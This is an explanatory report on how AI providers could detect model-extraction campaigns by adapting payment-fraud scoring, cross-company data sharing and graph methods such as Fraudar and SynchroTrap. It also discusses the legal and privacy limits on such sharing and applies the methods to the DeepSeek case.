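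ViceROI suggests making the comparison for groups of accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical $200 subscriber uses $80 worth of the model each month and one in twenty uses over $1,000. A single account that uses $1,500 could easily belong to an enthusiastic programmer. If 300 accounts bought through one reseller typically use $1,500 each, it is less likely that they all belong to such programmers. Several developers may be sharing each account, or a relay may be selling access to it. The provider would still need other evidence to show that anyone was training a model.

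Free credits offer something closer to a conversion, because some customers who build a product with them will start paying when the credits run out. If hundreds of accounts from one promotion use all their credit within days and then stop sending requests, most of them were probably not building a product. Students and hobbyists do this too, so it would be a poor reason to ban anyone. But the provider could copy the ad networks' discounts by offering smaller credits through that promotion, without deciding which users were dishonest.

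An operator can also make extraction look like a legitimate product's traffic, as malware imitated conversions. A website and a plausible company name cost little. If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot did not need to pretend, because the requests it forwarded came from real users of its Kimi models. Relays that mix extraction with other people's requests can hide it, just as click fraud escaped ViceROI once honest visitors made up half of the traffic. When an operator pays the full API price, the provider has no bargain to detect. Economic evidence is therefore most useful against campaigns that rely on subscriptions, free credits or stolen payment details.

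Late detection is also less useful to an AI provider than to an ad network. An ad network that discovers false clicks a month later can refund the advertiser and repair most of the damage, so the advertising industry can accept filtering clicks afterwards. An AI provider cannot take back an answer, and a refund would go to the operator of the extraction campaign. ViceROI gave good results with as little as two weeks of past data. Alibaba's campaign, at its average rate from May to July, would have collected about 23 million exchanges in that time.

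## Scoring payments for fraud: labels, thresholds and pooled data

A card issuer has a few milliseconds to answer an online payment request, and a thief may have the goods before anyone complains. An ad network, by contrast, can refund an advertiser for a false click weeks later. But issuers have a great advantage over most websites and ad networks because cardholders eventually tell them which payments were fraudulent, and they can train a statistical model on those reports.

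### How an issuer scores one payment

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) describe five layers of control, based on the system their industrial partner uses every day. Suppose someone uses a card to buy $200 headphones from a website at 3:10 a.m.

The first layer makes conventional checks, such as whether the card is active and has enough money available. The second applies blocking rules that investigators write by hand. These rules use only the information in the payment request. For example, one might refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. They have to be fast and almost never wrong, because they stop a payment outright. The headphones purchase passes both layers, and the issuer authorises the payment.

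The system then compares the payment with the cardholder's history. The values below are invented, but the researchers list features of this kind.

| In the request | Computed from past payments |
|---|---|
| Amount: $200 | Four times the cardholder's average payment |
| Shop: an electronics website | The cardholder's first payment there |
| Time: 03:10 | The sixth payment in a day, when one or two is usual |

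In the third layer, more hand-written rules assign scores to these features. In the researchers' example, a payment scores 0.95 if the previous payment was on another continent less than an hour earlier. Such rules catch only the schemes investigators already know, so the fourth layer is a statistical model trained on past payments. The researchers used a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts payments by a series of yes-or-no tests, and the forest averages the trees' results into a score between 0 and 1.

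Only about 0.2 per cent of the payments in the study were fraudulent, so a model could be 99.8 per cent accurate by approving all of them. The researchers therefore trained each tree on all the frauds and an equally large random sample of genuine payments, which makes the scores higher than the true probability of fraud. In a balanced sample, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a payment is fraudulent. But genuine payments are about 499 times as common as frauds, so the true odds are 9 to 499, a probability of 1.8 per cent. A score of 0.999 would correspond to about 67 per cent. This didn't affect the researchers, who only ranked payments by suspicion, but a company has to correct the score before weighing it against costs.

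In the last layer, investigators phone cardholders about the most suspicious payments, record whether each payment was genuine, and block the card if the payment was fraudulent.

### When refusing a payment is worthwhile

A shop or its payment processor can run a similar model before accepting an order, then approve the payment, decline it, or ask the buyer to prove their identity, for example with a code from the bank's app.

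Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss from a missed fraud and C the cost of refusing an honest customer. Approving the payment costs pL on average, and declining it costs (1 − p)C. Declining is therefore cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the headphones cost the shop $140 and a chargeback carries a $20 fee, so L is $160. If the shop refuses an honest buyer, it loses $60 of profit and perhaps $20 from future orders, so C is $80. The shop should decline when p exceeds 80 / 240, or 33 per cent. For a gift card that also sells for $200 but costs the shop $195, L is $215 and C is $25, so the shop should decline when p exceeds about 10 per cent.

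A challenge gives the shop a third option. Suppose it stops 90 per cent of fraudulent headphone orders, but a tenth of honest buyers give up, which costs the shop an average of $8 per honest buyer challenged. Challenging an order then costs 8(1 − p) + 16p, where the 16 is the tenth of the $160 fraud loss that remains. This is the cheapest option when p is between about 5 and 82 per cent, so the shop would approve orders below that range and decline those above it.

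The rule assumes that the company can act on every score, but investigators cannot. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that models built to minimise costs may produce many false alarms, which leads investigators to ignore further alerts. They prefer to measure precision, the share of checked cards that turn out to be compromised. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the 50 compromised that day, precision is 40 per cent, although no system could have scored above 50 per cent. Precision also rises and falls with the amount of fraud. All the models scored highest in February 2015, the month with the most compromised cards in the data.

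### Labels that arrive late

To train a model, an issuer needs labels, which are records of whether past payments were fraudulent. Investigators supply some within a day, but only for the few cards they have time to check. Most others depend on the cardholder and take longer. Some people read their statements weekly and others rarely, and the bank then has to process any dispute. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) describes the same delay for online merchants. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, perhaps a month, the issuer counts it as genuine. A few of these labels are wrong, because some cardholders never notice a fraud.

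The delay matters more because spending and fraud patterns change. Cardholders shop differently during holidays, and when a merchant blocks one scheme, criminals look for another weakness or another target. Researchers call such changes concept drift. If criminals start a new scheme on 1 March and disputes take a month, a model trained only on disputes will have no examples of it until April. Investigators could label an example on 2 March, but only if the existing model flagged the payment for review.

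Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders to test how to combine the two kinds of label. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all remaining labels arrived a week later.

| Model | Labels used for training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Recent payments on cards that investigators checked | More precise alerts than the delayed or mixed model, but the worst ranking of payments overall |
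| Delayed | All payments from eight earlier days | Less precise alerts |
| Mixed | Both kinds in one training set | Less precise alerts |
| Combined | An average of the investigated and delayed models' scores | The most precise alerts |

Mixing the labels worked poorly because the investigators' few findings were lost among the delayed labels. With separate models, those findings count for half of the final score. Changing the weights each day gave almost no improvement over equal weights.

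They also joined payments from non-consecutive months to create ten sudden changes in behaviour. After a change, the combined model's precision fell by 7.7 per cent and the delayed model's by 12.5 per cent. In another comparison, a model that unrealistically received correct labels for every recent payment did better than the delayed model, so the wait for labels caused part of the delayed model's weakness. Letting investigators check more cards per day also improved precision, so a company can use this result to judge whether hiring more investigators would be worth the cost.

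Investigators' labels are biased as well as scarce, because they cover only payments that a model had already flagged as risky. A standard correction gives more weight to under-represented kinds of payment, but it made the model trained on these labels worse. The under-represented payments were the least likely to be fraudulent, so the correction reduced the influence of likely frauds. The same correction worked when the researchers selected payments at random from those above €500, a choice that did not depend on suspected fraud.

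Investigators could reduce the bias by also checking some payments that look harmless. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because these checks take time from riskier cases. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless assesses strategies for choosing which payments to investigate, and combines a model trained on investigators' findings with one trained on delayed labels.

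Disputes are valuable because they don't depend on the fraud model. A cardholder can report a fraudulent payment that the system scored at 0.01, and the issuer then learns that it missed the fraud and what the payment looked like.

### Recent results from Stripe

Stripe processes online payments for businesses and sells them a fraud detection product called Radar. In 2025 Stripe announced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions, and said the model had increased detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64 per cent. *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with a Stripe executive, reports that detection rose from 59 to 97 per cent, so the 64 per cent is a relative increase. The share of attacks missed fell from 41 to 3 per cent. The model analyses recent activity involving the buyer, card, device and merchant together.

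This is a large improvement, but card testing is a favourable case because it produces bursts of similar payments. A detection rate also doesn't measure how many legitimate payments a model blocks.

Stripe has since used its data to detect people who sign up for AI companies' free trials with no intention of paying. Stripe employees Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that the company's models detected 6.2 times more abusive trials between November 2025 and February 2026. AI start-ups that let anyone sign up for a trial and use the API directly saw ten times as many attempts at abuse as AI companies that sell to large businesses.

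The new detector uses the history of cards, devices and payments across all of Stripe's customers. It checks whether a card has been used for trials elsewhere and whether those trials led to a successful charge. It also checks whether an email domain is new or temporary. The first digits of a card number identify the card's issuer and type, which helps Stripe recognise virtual cards. At four fast-growing AI businesses, Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky trials in two months and estimated that this prevented $4.4 million in losses from computing costs.

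That is $8 per trial, so the company can apply the cost rule. Suppose one honest trial user in ten becomes a paying customer worth $40 in profit. Refusing an honest user then costs $4 on average, and the company should block a trial when the probability of abuse exceeds 4 / (4 + 8), or 33 per cent. A start-up that expected each new customer to be worth $400 would need to be 83 per cent sure of abuse before blocking a trial.

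Lin and Wang report that the detector predicts abuse with "90% accuracy", but they give no false positive rate. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, so it depends heavily on how common abuse is. Stripe links over a sixth of AI companies' sign-ups to multi-account abuse, in which one person opens several accounts to reuse promotions or spread out the use of stolen cards. If trial abuse were equally common, a detector that approved everyone would be about 83 per cent accurate.

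Stripe later reported blocking more than 3.3 million risky sign-ups in one month at eight AI businesses, according to Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout*. All of these figures come from Stripe, which sells the product. Its *Updates to Radar pricing (January 2027)* cites growing fraud and new features to justify higher prices. A count of blocked sign-ups also includes honest people whom the detector refused, and any losses attributed to them inflate the estimate of prevented losses.

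### Ten million accounts

Extraction is probably much rarer among a provider's customers than trial abuse is among sign-ups, which changes what a detector can achieve. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them abusive, and a detector that catches 80 per cent of the abusive ones. The detector finds 20,000 abusive accounts whatever its false positive rate, but the number of honest accounts it flags varies enormously with that rate.

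| False positive rate | Abusive accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 9,975 | 67% |
| 1% | 20,000 | 99,750 | 17% |
| 3.16% | 20,000 | 315,210 | 6% |

Venugopalan and colleagues measured the last of these rates for their fingerprint rules. At that rate, a detector would flag nearly 16 honest accounts for every abusive one. Even at 0.1 per cent, a third of the flagged accounts would be honest, and a team that could investigate 100 a day would need about 300 days to check them all.

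The same detector would have much higher precision where abuse is common. If one sign-up in six were abusive, 80 per cent detection and a 3.16 per cent false positive rate would give a precision of about 84 per cent. A provider can therefore act on weaker evidence at a free sign-up page than among long-standing business customers. But most abuse at sign-up comes from people seeking free use, so high precision there is weak evidence that the detector can identify extraction.

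### What pooled payment data reveals

A bank sees only its own customers' card payments. If criminals break into a restaurant's payment system and copy 2,000 cards issued by 50 banks, each bank has about 40 victims. Those victims' payments over the last few months include hundreds of shops, so the restaurant may not stand out. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries payments for all 50 banks. It can see that most of the 2,000 cards were used at the same restaurant before the fraud began, and warn the banks about other cards used there.

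Payment companies also share information about merchants. Mastercard maintains a list called MATCH, where banks that handle payments for merchants record the ones they have dropped for reasons such as fraud or excessive chargebacks. Other banks check the list before they accept a new merchant, which makes it harder for a dishonest merchant to switch banks. It also makes switching harder for an honest merchant listed by mistake.

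Stripe's trial detector works on a similar principle. Each AI company sees one new customer with a valid card, but Stripe can see that someone has already used the card to start trials at a dozen other companies without ever paying for anything.

### What AI companies could see together

Extraction campaigns also spread across companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese labs distribute their requests over several providers, platforms and routes to avoid detection at any single point, and automatically switch routes when one is blocked. The agencies list Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among DeepSeek's targets. They recommend that companies correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators.

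The table shows what each kind of company would normally be able to observe. It is inferred from their roles.

| Company | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Prompts, accounts and payment methods on its own API | The same operator's accounts with other providers |
| Cloud platform | A customer's identity, servers and use of several models | Accounts opened directly with the AI providers |
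| Aggregator | One customer's requests to many companies' models | What that customer does through other routes |
| Payment processor | One card's use at many companies | The prompts |

Together, these companies could notice patterns that each would miss. For example, if one provider bans 500 accounts at noon and 500 quiet accounts at another provider become busy within the hour, the same operator may control both groups.

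Pooling can also reduce false positives. Suppose all customers in the invented population use two providers, each with a detector that catches 80 per cent of abuse and has a 1 per cent false positive rate. Alone, each detector has a precision of 17 per cent. If the detectors make mistakes independently, both will flag 16,000 abusive customers but only about 1,000 honest ones, a precision of 94 per cent. In practice their mistakes would often coincide. For example, a company comparing models might send both providers the same test questions, and both detectors might flag it for the same reason, so the second alert would add little evidence.

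Shared labels can also become circular. If provider A bans an account and tells provider B, which then bans the same customer, A should not treat B's decision as confirmation. Companies need to share the evidence along with each label, and an honest customer needs a way to correct a wrong label before several providers refuse service.

### What they share now

The Frontier Model Forum announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. All six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are parties to it, according to testimony to Congress by the Forum's executive director (Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives threat actors, attack methods and technical threat indicators as examples of what members may exchange. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat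 Model Copying in China* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun using the Forum to detect hostile distillation in particular.

The exchange seems to be limited. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Meserole as saying that members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article also notes that the Forum has no start-up members and does not include SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Forum members can therefore see only part of a campaign that uses both Grok and Claude.

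Anthropic has already used observations shared by other companies to identify some of the labs it named in February. In April 2026 the White House planned to tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation and to help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Just Security notes that CNAS has suggested companies exchange account indicators, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and two companies can compare hashes without showing each other the text. But an ordinary hash changes completely if one character changes, so comparing hashes would miss the varied prompts that extraction campaigns send. Hashing only the fixed part of a prompt would help until the campaign's operator rewrote that part too.

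### Competition law

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a joint decision about which customers to refuse could look like a boycott. Just Security argues that uncertainty about the law deters AI companies more than any clear prohibition does. Some sharing is presumably legal, but that depends on the facts of each case, and cautious company lawyers are unlikely to let engineers contact their counterparts directly. In late 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion, but the answer often takes months, and an extraction campaign may be over by then.

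Cybersecurity companies had a similar problem a decade earlier. In 2014 the two agencies said that competition law should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Some companies still hesitated to share, partly because the statement did not protect them from private lawsuits, and in 2015 Congress passed a law that did. That law covers traditional cybersecurity but not the newer risks from AI.

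In July 2026 a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced a bill modelled on the 2015 law. It would protect companies that share information to address listed AI risks, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security. A company that was sued would have to prove it acted in good faith and only to address such a risk. The article's authors support the bill, and their institute advised its sponsors.

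The bill's wording might cause difficulty when sharing is most useful, because a provider that finds 300 suspicious accounts usually doesn't know yet who controls them. If the accounts turn out to belong to an American start-up or a European university, the distillation clause would not cover them, and the provider might have to defend its decision to share on other grounds.

Others see less need for a new law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller says existing law already offers several ways to cooperate on safety, with different degrees of protection. Technical guidance might also help. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate proposal for NIST, the federal standards agency, to help companies counter distillation.

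AI companies have also sought a broad exemption that would let them slow down development together. The Trump administration dismissed this request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Exchanging the network addresses of suspicious accounts threatens competition much less than agreeing when to release products. But the July bill covers both, so opponents of a coordinated slowdown may also delay the protection for sharing signals.

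### Privacy and prompts that providers do not keep

Sharing prompts is harder to justify than sharing card payment records, which are short and list an amount, a time and a shop. A prompt can contain a patient's medical history or a company's unreleased source code, and a provider that passed it to a rival could break both privacy law and the customer's contract. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is strictly necessary. Providers could more easily justify sharing addresses, payment details and summaries of behaviour, although these can also identify people.

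Some business customers also buy access under contracts that forbid the provider from keeping their prompts. Depending on the contract, the provider may still be able to run a detector while it answers a request and keep the score. But an investigator who becomes suspicious a month later will have no text to read. A bank can attach a late chargeback to a payment record it has kept and train its model on that record, but an AI provider that learns in November that an account was extracting answers in September may have only request counts and scores to train on. The provider could ask for more proof of identity before it agrees to such a contract, since it will have fewer chances to find abuse afterwards.

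### Extraction without chargebacks

When an operator pays with stolen cards, the cardholders dispute the payments within weeks, and the provider can then label the accounts as fraudulent and look for others linked to them. But the label shows only that someone stole a card, and the thief might have wanted free coding help. A fraud model trained on these labels will detect payment fraud, including fraud that supports extraction.

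If the operator pays with a valid company card, nobody disputes the charges. Under the card issuer's usual rule, the provider would label the account genuine after a month and train its next fraud model to treat similar accounts as honest. Using payment history could make this worse. Stripe's detector considers whether a card's earlier trials led to successful charges. This is a sensible way to detect trial abuse, but it would make a well-funded lab that pays every bill look like an excellent customer.

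The provider has to get its labels from investigations instead, and it usually uses its own detector to choose what to investigate. Suppose 20,000 of the 25,000 abusive accounts in the earlier example send synchronised traffic, while the other 5,000 send slow, varied traffic. The detector flags the first group and investigators confirm that it is abusive, but nobody examines the second. According to its records, the provider has caught every abusive account, and those records would look the same if there were 50,000 slow accounts. Investigating flagged accounts lets a provider measure its precision but not its detection rate.

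The provider has the equivalent of the card experiment's model trained on investigated payments, but not of the one trained on labels that arrived later. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that the model trained on investigated payments gave precise alerts but was the worst at ranking payments overall. They could discover this weakness only because disputes eventually gave them labels for the payments that nobody had investigated.

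An investigation of extraction is also less conclusive than a phone call to a cardholder. The cardholder knows whether the payment was genuine and usually has no reason to lie, but the owner of a suspicious account has good reason to. Anthropic did find some outside evidence in MiniMax's published product plans, which supports its conclusion about a campaign it had already found but can't reveal any that Anthropic missed.

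The cost rule is also hard to apply, because without chargebacks the provider cannot check its estimate of the harm. Suppose a campaign uses 5,000 accounts and an honest business customer is worth $5,000. If the provider values the total harm at $50 million, or $10,000 per account, it should block an account when the probability of abuse exceeds 33 per cent. If it values the harm at $500 million, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. Both estimates may also overstate the benefit of blocking a single account, because an operator who can move the traffic elsewhere loses only the cost of replacing that account.

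Concept drift is probably faster too. Operators can switch to a new model within a day of its release, as MiniMax did, so a detector trained on last month's extraction prompts could soon be out of date. Honest customers also change what they do when a new model appears, and some of their new uses will resemble extraction.

Providers could obtain more independent labels in several ways, all more expensive than waiting for a cardholder to complain. One is to investigate accounts chosen at random. If one account in 400 were abusive, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 25 abusive accounts, and checking the sample at an hour per account would take one investigator between five and six years. Choosing more of the sample from accounts with middling scores would probably find more abuse for the same effort, and providers could correct for the uneven selection because they would know each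 account's chance of being chosen.

Providers could also run their own test campaigns and count how many of the accounts the detector catches. Venugopalan and colleagues used the same principle when they bought bot traffic, but a provider's staff might not imitate real operators well. To find accounts that belong to relays, a provider could buy access from one, send a prompt with a unique phrase and see which account it arrives from. That label would not depend on the detector, but it would identify only the relay, not which of its customers, if any, were training a model.

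## Finding rings of linked accounts

Once a provider confirms that an account is abusive, it can look for others that the same operator controls. Banks and social networks search for such rings because each account may look ordinary by itself. An account that sends two prompts a day, like those in the campaign against OpenAI, hardly stands out, but it may share a payment card or a daily schedule with many others.

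### Drawing the graph

To search for rings, an investigator builds a graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. The nodes on one side are accounts, and those on the other are cards, devices, network addresses and phone numbers. The investigator links each account to the ones it has used. Two accounts that paid with the same card are then two links apart.

The simplest search groups accounts that share any attribute and keeps merging groups that overlap. Suppose an operator runs 40 accounts with eight cards and five laptops. Merging may correctly join all 40. But if one of the operator's staff logs in from a university whose 5,000 users share one IP address, the group gains 5,000 unrelated users. Some of them also use a mobile network that puts thousands of subscribers behind one address, so the next merge adds those subscribers too.

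Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, found that most IP addresses from which people logged in to Facebook had fewer than 100 users a day, but a few had more than 100,000. Ignoring the busiest addresses helps but may not be enough, because in a randomly linked network, one giant group forms as soon as accounts average more than one link each.

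Payment companies therefore distinguish strong links from weak ones. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (2025) treats shared phone numbers, cards, email addresses, national identity numbers and bank accounts as strong evidence that two accounts have the same owner. A shared IP address is a weak link because it may only mean that two people used the same public network. A search that uses only strong links rarely links unrelated accounts, but it misses many rings because their operators avoid reusing such details. The paper's system uses both kinds of link and has found previously undetected rings in production.

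Even a strong link, such as a shared payment card, can be misleading. A stolen card links the thief's accounts to the victim's, and a company card links colleagues who have done nothing wrong.

### Spreading suspicion from known fraud

*APATE* (Van Vlasselaer, Bravo and colleagues, 2015) starts from payments already known to be fraudulent and spreads suspicion along the links of a graph that connects cardholders to merchants through payments. The same calculation would work on accounts and devices.

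The calculation assigns each known fraud an initial amount of suspicion, with more for recent frauds. Links also weaken with time, so a payment made h hours ago has a link of weight e^(−γh), where γ sets how fast the weight falls. The researchers ran the calculation three times, choosing γ so that the weights approached zero after about a day, a week and a month.

In each round, every node divides its suspicion among its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links. The rounds continue until the scores hardly change:

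ξₖ = α Q ξₖ₋₁ + (1 − α) z

Here ξₖ is the list of all scores after k rounds, Q records what share each node passes to each neighbour, and z is the starting suspicion of the known frauds. The researchers set α to 0.85, so 15 per cent of the suspicion returns to the known frauds in every round. Without this return, the final scores would depend on how many links each node had, not on where the fraud was. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, uses the same kind of formula.

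Suppose a provider has banned an account that used a card shared by six accounts and an IP address shared by 5,000, and all links have equal weight. The banned account starts with a suspicion score of 1. In the first round, it passes 0.425 to the card and 0.425 to the address. In the second, the card and the address each divide about 0.36 equally among their accounts, so each account on the card receives 0.06 and each account on the address receives 0.00007. Strangers on the university network are therefore barely affected, even without a specific rule to protect them.

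Van Vlasselaer and colleagues trained a random forest on these scores and on data about each cardholder's habits. They used five weeks of online payments from a large Belgian card issuer, about 3.3 million in all, and tested the model on the last week. The model scored a randomly chosen fraudulent payment higher than a randomly chosen genuine one 98.6 per cent of the time. It caught 87.4 per cent of the fraud while wrongly flagging at most 1 per cent of genuine payments.

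The paper gives inconsistent fraud rates, with 0.78 per cent of payments in one place and 48,000 frauds, or about 1.5 per cent, in another. Precision would be roughly 41 per cent at the lower rate and 56 per cent at the higher one. These results are for the whole model, so they do not measure the graph's own contribution. The model did better with both kinds of information than with either alone.

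Suspicion spreads only from known fraud, so a new ring with no link to it scores zero. If a provider bans an honest company by mistake, the calculation will also raise the scores of everyone who shares its cards.

### Searching for unusually dense groups

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, need no known frauds. They designed their algorithm, Fraudar, to catch people who sell fake followers and reviews. A seller might use 500 accounts to follow 200 paying customers, which creates up to 100,000 links among only 700 nodes. Fraudar searches for groups that are dense in this sense. It defines the density of a group S as

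g(S) = f(S) / |S|

where |S| is the number of nodes in the group and f(S) is the total weight of the links inside it. A company can also add a suspicion score for each node to f(S), for example from its payment-fraud model.

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so Fraudar works by removal:

1. Start with every node in the graph.
2. Remove the node whose removal reduces f(S) least, and record the density of what remains.
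3. Repeat until no nodes are left.
4. Return the densest group recorded on the way.

Widely shared attributes create many links without being suspicious, so Fraudar gives each link the weight 1 / log(d + 5), where d is the number of accounts that share the attribute. The table uses natural logarithms to compare the weights for a card shared by six accounts and an IP address shared by 5,000 other accounts.

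| | Card and its 6 accounts | IP address and its 5,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 7 | 5,001 |
| Density if every link counts as 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Fraudar's weight per link | 1 / ln 11 = 0.417 | 1 / ln 5,005 = 0.117 |
| Fraudar's density | 0.36 | 0.12 |

With equal weights, the university network would look more suspicious than the card. With Fraudar's weights, the card's group is three times as dense as the university's. The algorithm begins with all 5,008 nodes, at a density of 0.118. Removing a university account reduces the total weight by only 0.117, compared with 0.417 for an account on the card, so the algorithm removes the university accounts first. When only the card and its six accounts remain, the density is 0.36. Removing any of the six would lower the density, so Fraudar returns that group.

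One shared card is still weak evidence, but a ring usually shares more. If 60 accounts used ten cards, six accounts to a card, and someone had logged in to all 60 from each of four laptops, the density would be 1.11. But if 60 employees of an honest company each had an account, and all the accounts shared one company card and one office address, the density would be 0.46, higher than that of the six accounts on one card. Density measures only how much accounts share, so the provider still has to find out why they share it.

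Hooi and colleagues proved that the group Fraudar returns is always at least half as dense as the densest group in the graph. If it returns a group with a density of 0.4, no group can exceed 0.8. This limits how much fraud can go unnoticed. On a set of TripAdvisor reviews, 50 fake accounts promoting 100 products could be sure of escaping detection only if they created fewer than 2 per cent of the 5,000 possible links, assuming that at least half of each product's reviews were fake. The limit is looser where honest users form dense groups, because a ring much less dense than those groups is unlikely to be found.

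Fraudsters also cannot lower their ring's density by linking its accounts to popular, innocent attributes. A link's weight depends on how many accounts share the attribute, so adding links to other attributes does not change the weight of the links inside the ring.

Hooi and colleagues ran Fraudar on a 2009 record of 1.47 billion follows among 41.7 million Twitter users. It returned 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68 per cent of all possible links between them. The researchers then examined random samples without knowing which accounts Fraudar had picked. In these samples, 57 per cent of the detected followers and 40 per cent of the detected accounts they followed were deleted, suspended or judged fraudulent, compared with 12 per cent of random other users and 25 per cent of users with similar numbers of followers. Many of the detected accounts had openly advertised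 services that sell followers, and Twitter had taken no action against them for seven years.

Fraudar's density measure remains in use. *Dupin* (2025), a technical report on fraud detection in very large graphs, includes it among five representative measures.

The guarantee is less useful against extraction than against fake followers. Someone who sells followers has to create dense links, because those links are the product. An extraction operator can save money and effort by sharing cards and devices across accounts, but could collect the same answers without sharing them.

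### Clustering accounts that act together

Accounts can also be linked by when they act. Facebook's internal system CopyCatch looked for groups of accounts that liked the same pages at about the same times. Its method depended on an account being able to like a page only once, so it didn't suit actions that people repeat, such as logging in. Cao and colleagues built SynchroTrap to handle both kinds of action.

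SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object. The object might be the page that the account liked or the IP address it used. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set period, such as an hour. The system then compares each pair of accounts over a longer period, such as a week, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

similarity = matching actions / (actions by A + actions by B − matching actions)

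If A acted 10 times, B acted 12 times and 8 of their actions matched, their similarity is 8 / 14, or 0.57. SynchroTrap links every pair above a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a cluster. The same kind of merging earlier joined a ring to a university, but SynchroTrap would not link two students who use one address at unrelated times.

Cao and colleagues think an attacker's accounts act at around the same time for economic reasons. Attackers rent a limited number of machines for a limited time, and their customers set deadlines. In one example, 450 accounts uploaded diet pill advertisements over a week while switching among a few IP addresses. Uploads from 450 ordinary accounts were scattered across the week and came from many more addresses.

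Facebook deployed SynchroTrap on five features of Facebook and Instagram. In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts.

| Feature | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in a checked sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
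| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |

Facebook's other systems had missed about 1.9 million of these accounts, although two of the five features had previously lacked a dedicated defence. Many of the accounts belonged to real people. In a sample caught installing dishonest apps, attackers had hijacked 43 per cent with malware and 21 per cent by tricking the owners. A check of each account's age or friends could easily have missed these hijacked accounts.

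The high precision depends partly on Facebook's security team discarding clusters below 200 accounts. They chose that threshold because almost every account in larger clusters turned out to be malicious. A provider that copied this rule would ignore a ring of 150 accounts. The study also gives no detection rate, since nobody knows how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how many accounts can use one object without being caught, but the limit is too high to have much practical value. With hourly matching over a week, the formula allows up to about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. The true limit may be far lower, but mathematicians have not worked it out.

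On a model API, timing would probably be weaker evidence than on Facebook. People upload photos at irregular times, whereas thousands of unrelated companies may schedule their programs to start at midnight. A provider could remove many of these coincidences by also requiring the accounts to share a payment card, an address or an unusual prompt template.

### Learning from the graph

The methods described so far use fixed formulas. A graph neural network instead learns from labelled examples how much an account's neighbours matter. It starts with a list of numbers for each account, such as its age and average payment, and repeatedly combines each list with those of neighbouring nodes. After a few rounds, an account's list also reflects the accounts that share its cards, and the network converts that list into a fraud score.

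*RGH-GNN* (2026) applies this to card fraud. A conventional model first scores the risk of fraud, and these scores become weights on the graph's main links. The system also connects accounts that share an address, email domain or card type. It leaves out common email providers, a cruder version of Fraudar's weighting. A shared card type also seems weak evidence, because many people can hold the same type.

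*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes two difficulties in detecting fraud with these networks. Fraudsters connect themselves to honest accounts, so some networks filter out misleading neighbours before combining the numbers. Labelled payments are scarce, so some networks also learn from unlabelled ones. Because of regulation, financial companies also need decisions that an auditor can check. An AI provider would have a similar problem with appeals, because an employee can check that an account shares a card with 59 others more easily than they can check a neural network's score.

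Without chargebacks for extraction, AI providers have even fewer labels. Fraudar and SynchroTrap are probably easier for them to adopt, because they need none.

### The links in the DeepSeek case

Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek's accounts had several of these links, including shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic believed the accounts were used for load balancing, which means dividing work among them to get more done, keep going if one fails and avoid detection.

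All three methods could have used this evidence. As soon as Anthropic banned one account, suspicion could have spread to the others through their shared payment methods. Fraudar might have found the accounts without a ban if they shared enough cards, and SynchroTrap might have found them by their timing. The campaign was by far the smallest of the three Anthropic reported in February, so links between accounts can reveal a campaign with modest volume.

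However, the case provides no error rates. Anthropic has not published which algorithms it used, how many accounts shared each payment method or how many honest groups looked similar. Load balancing is also normal engineering practice. A company with a busy product divides its requests among many servers, and its departments may have separate accounts on one company card. Such a company can usually explain who owns the accounts, and the provider can check that explanation.

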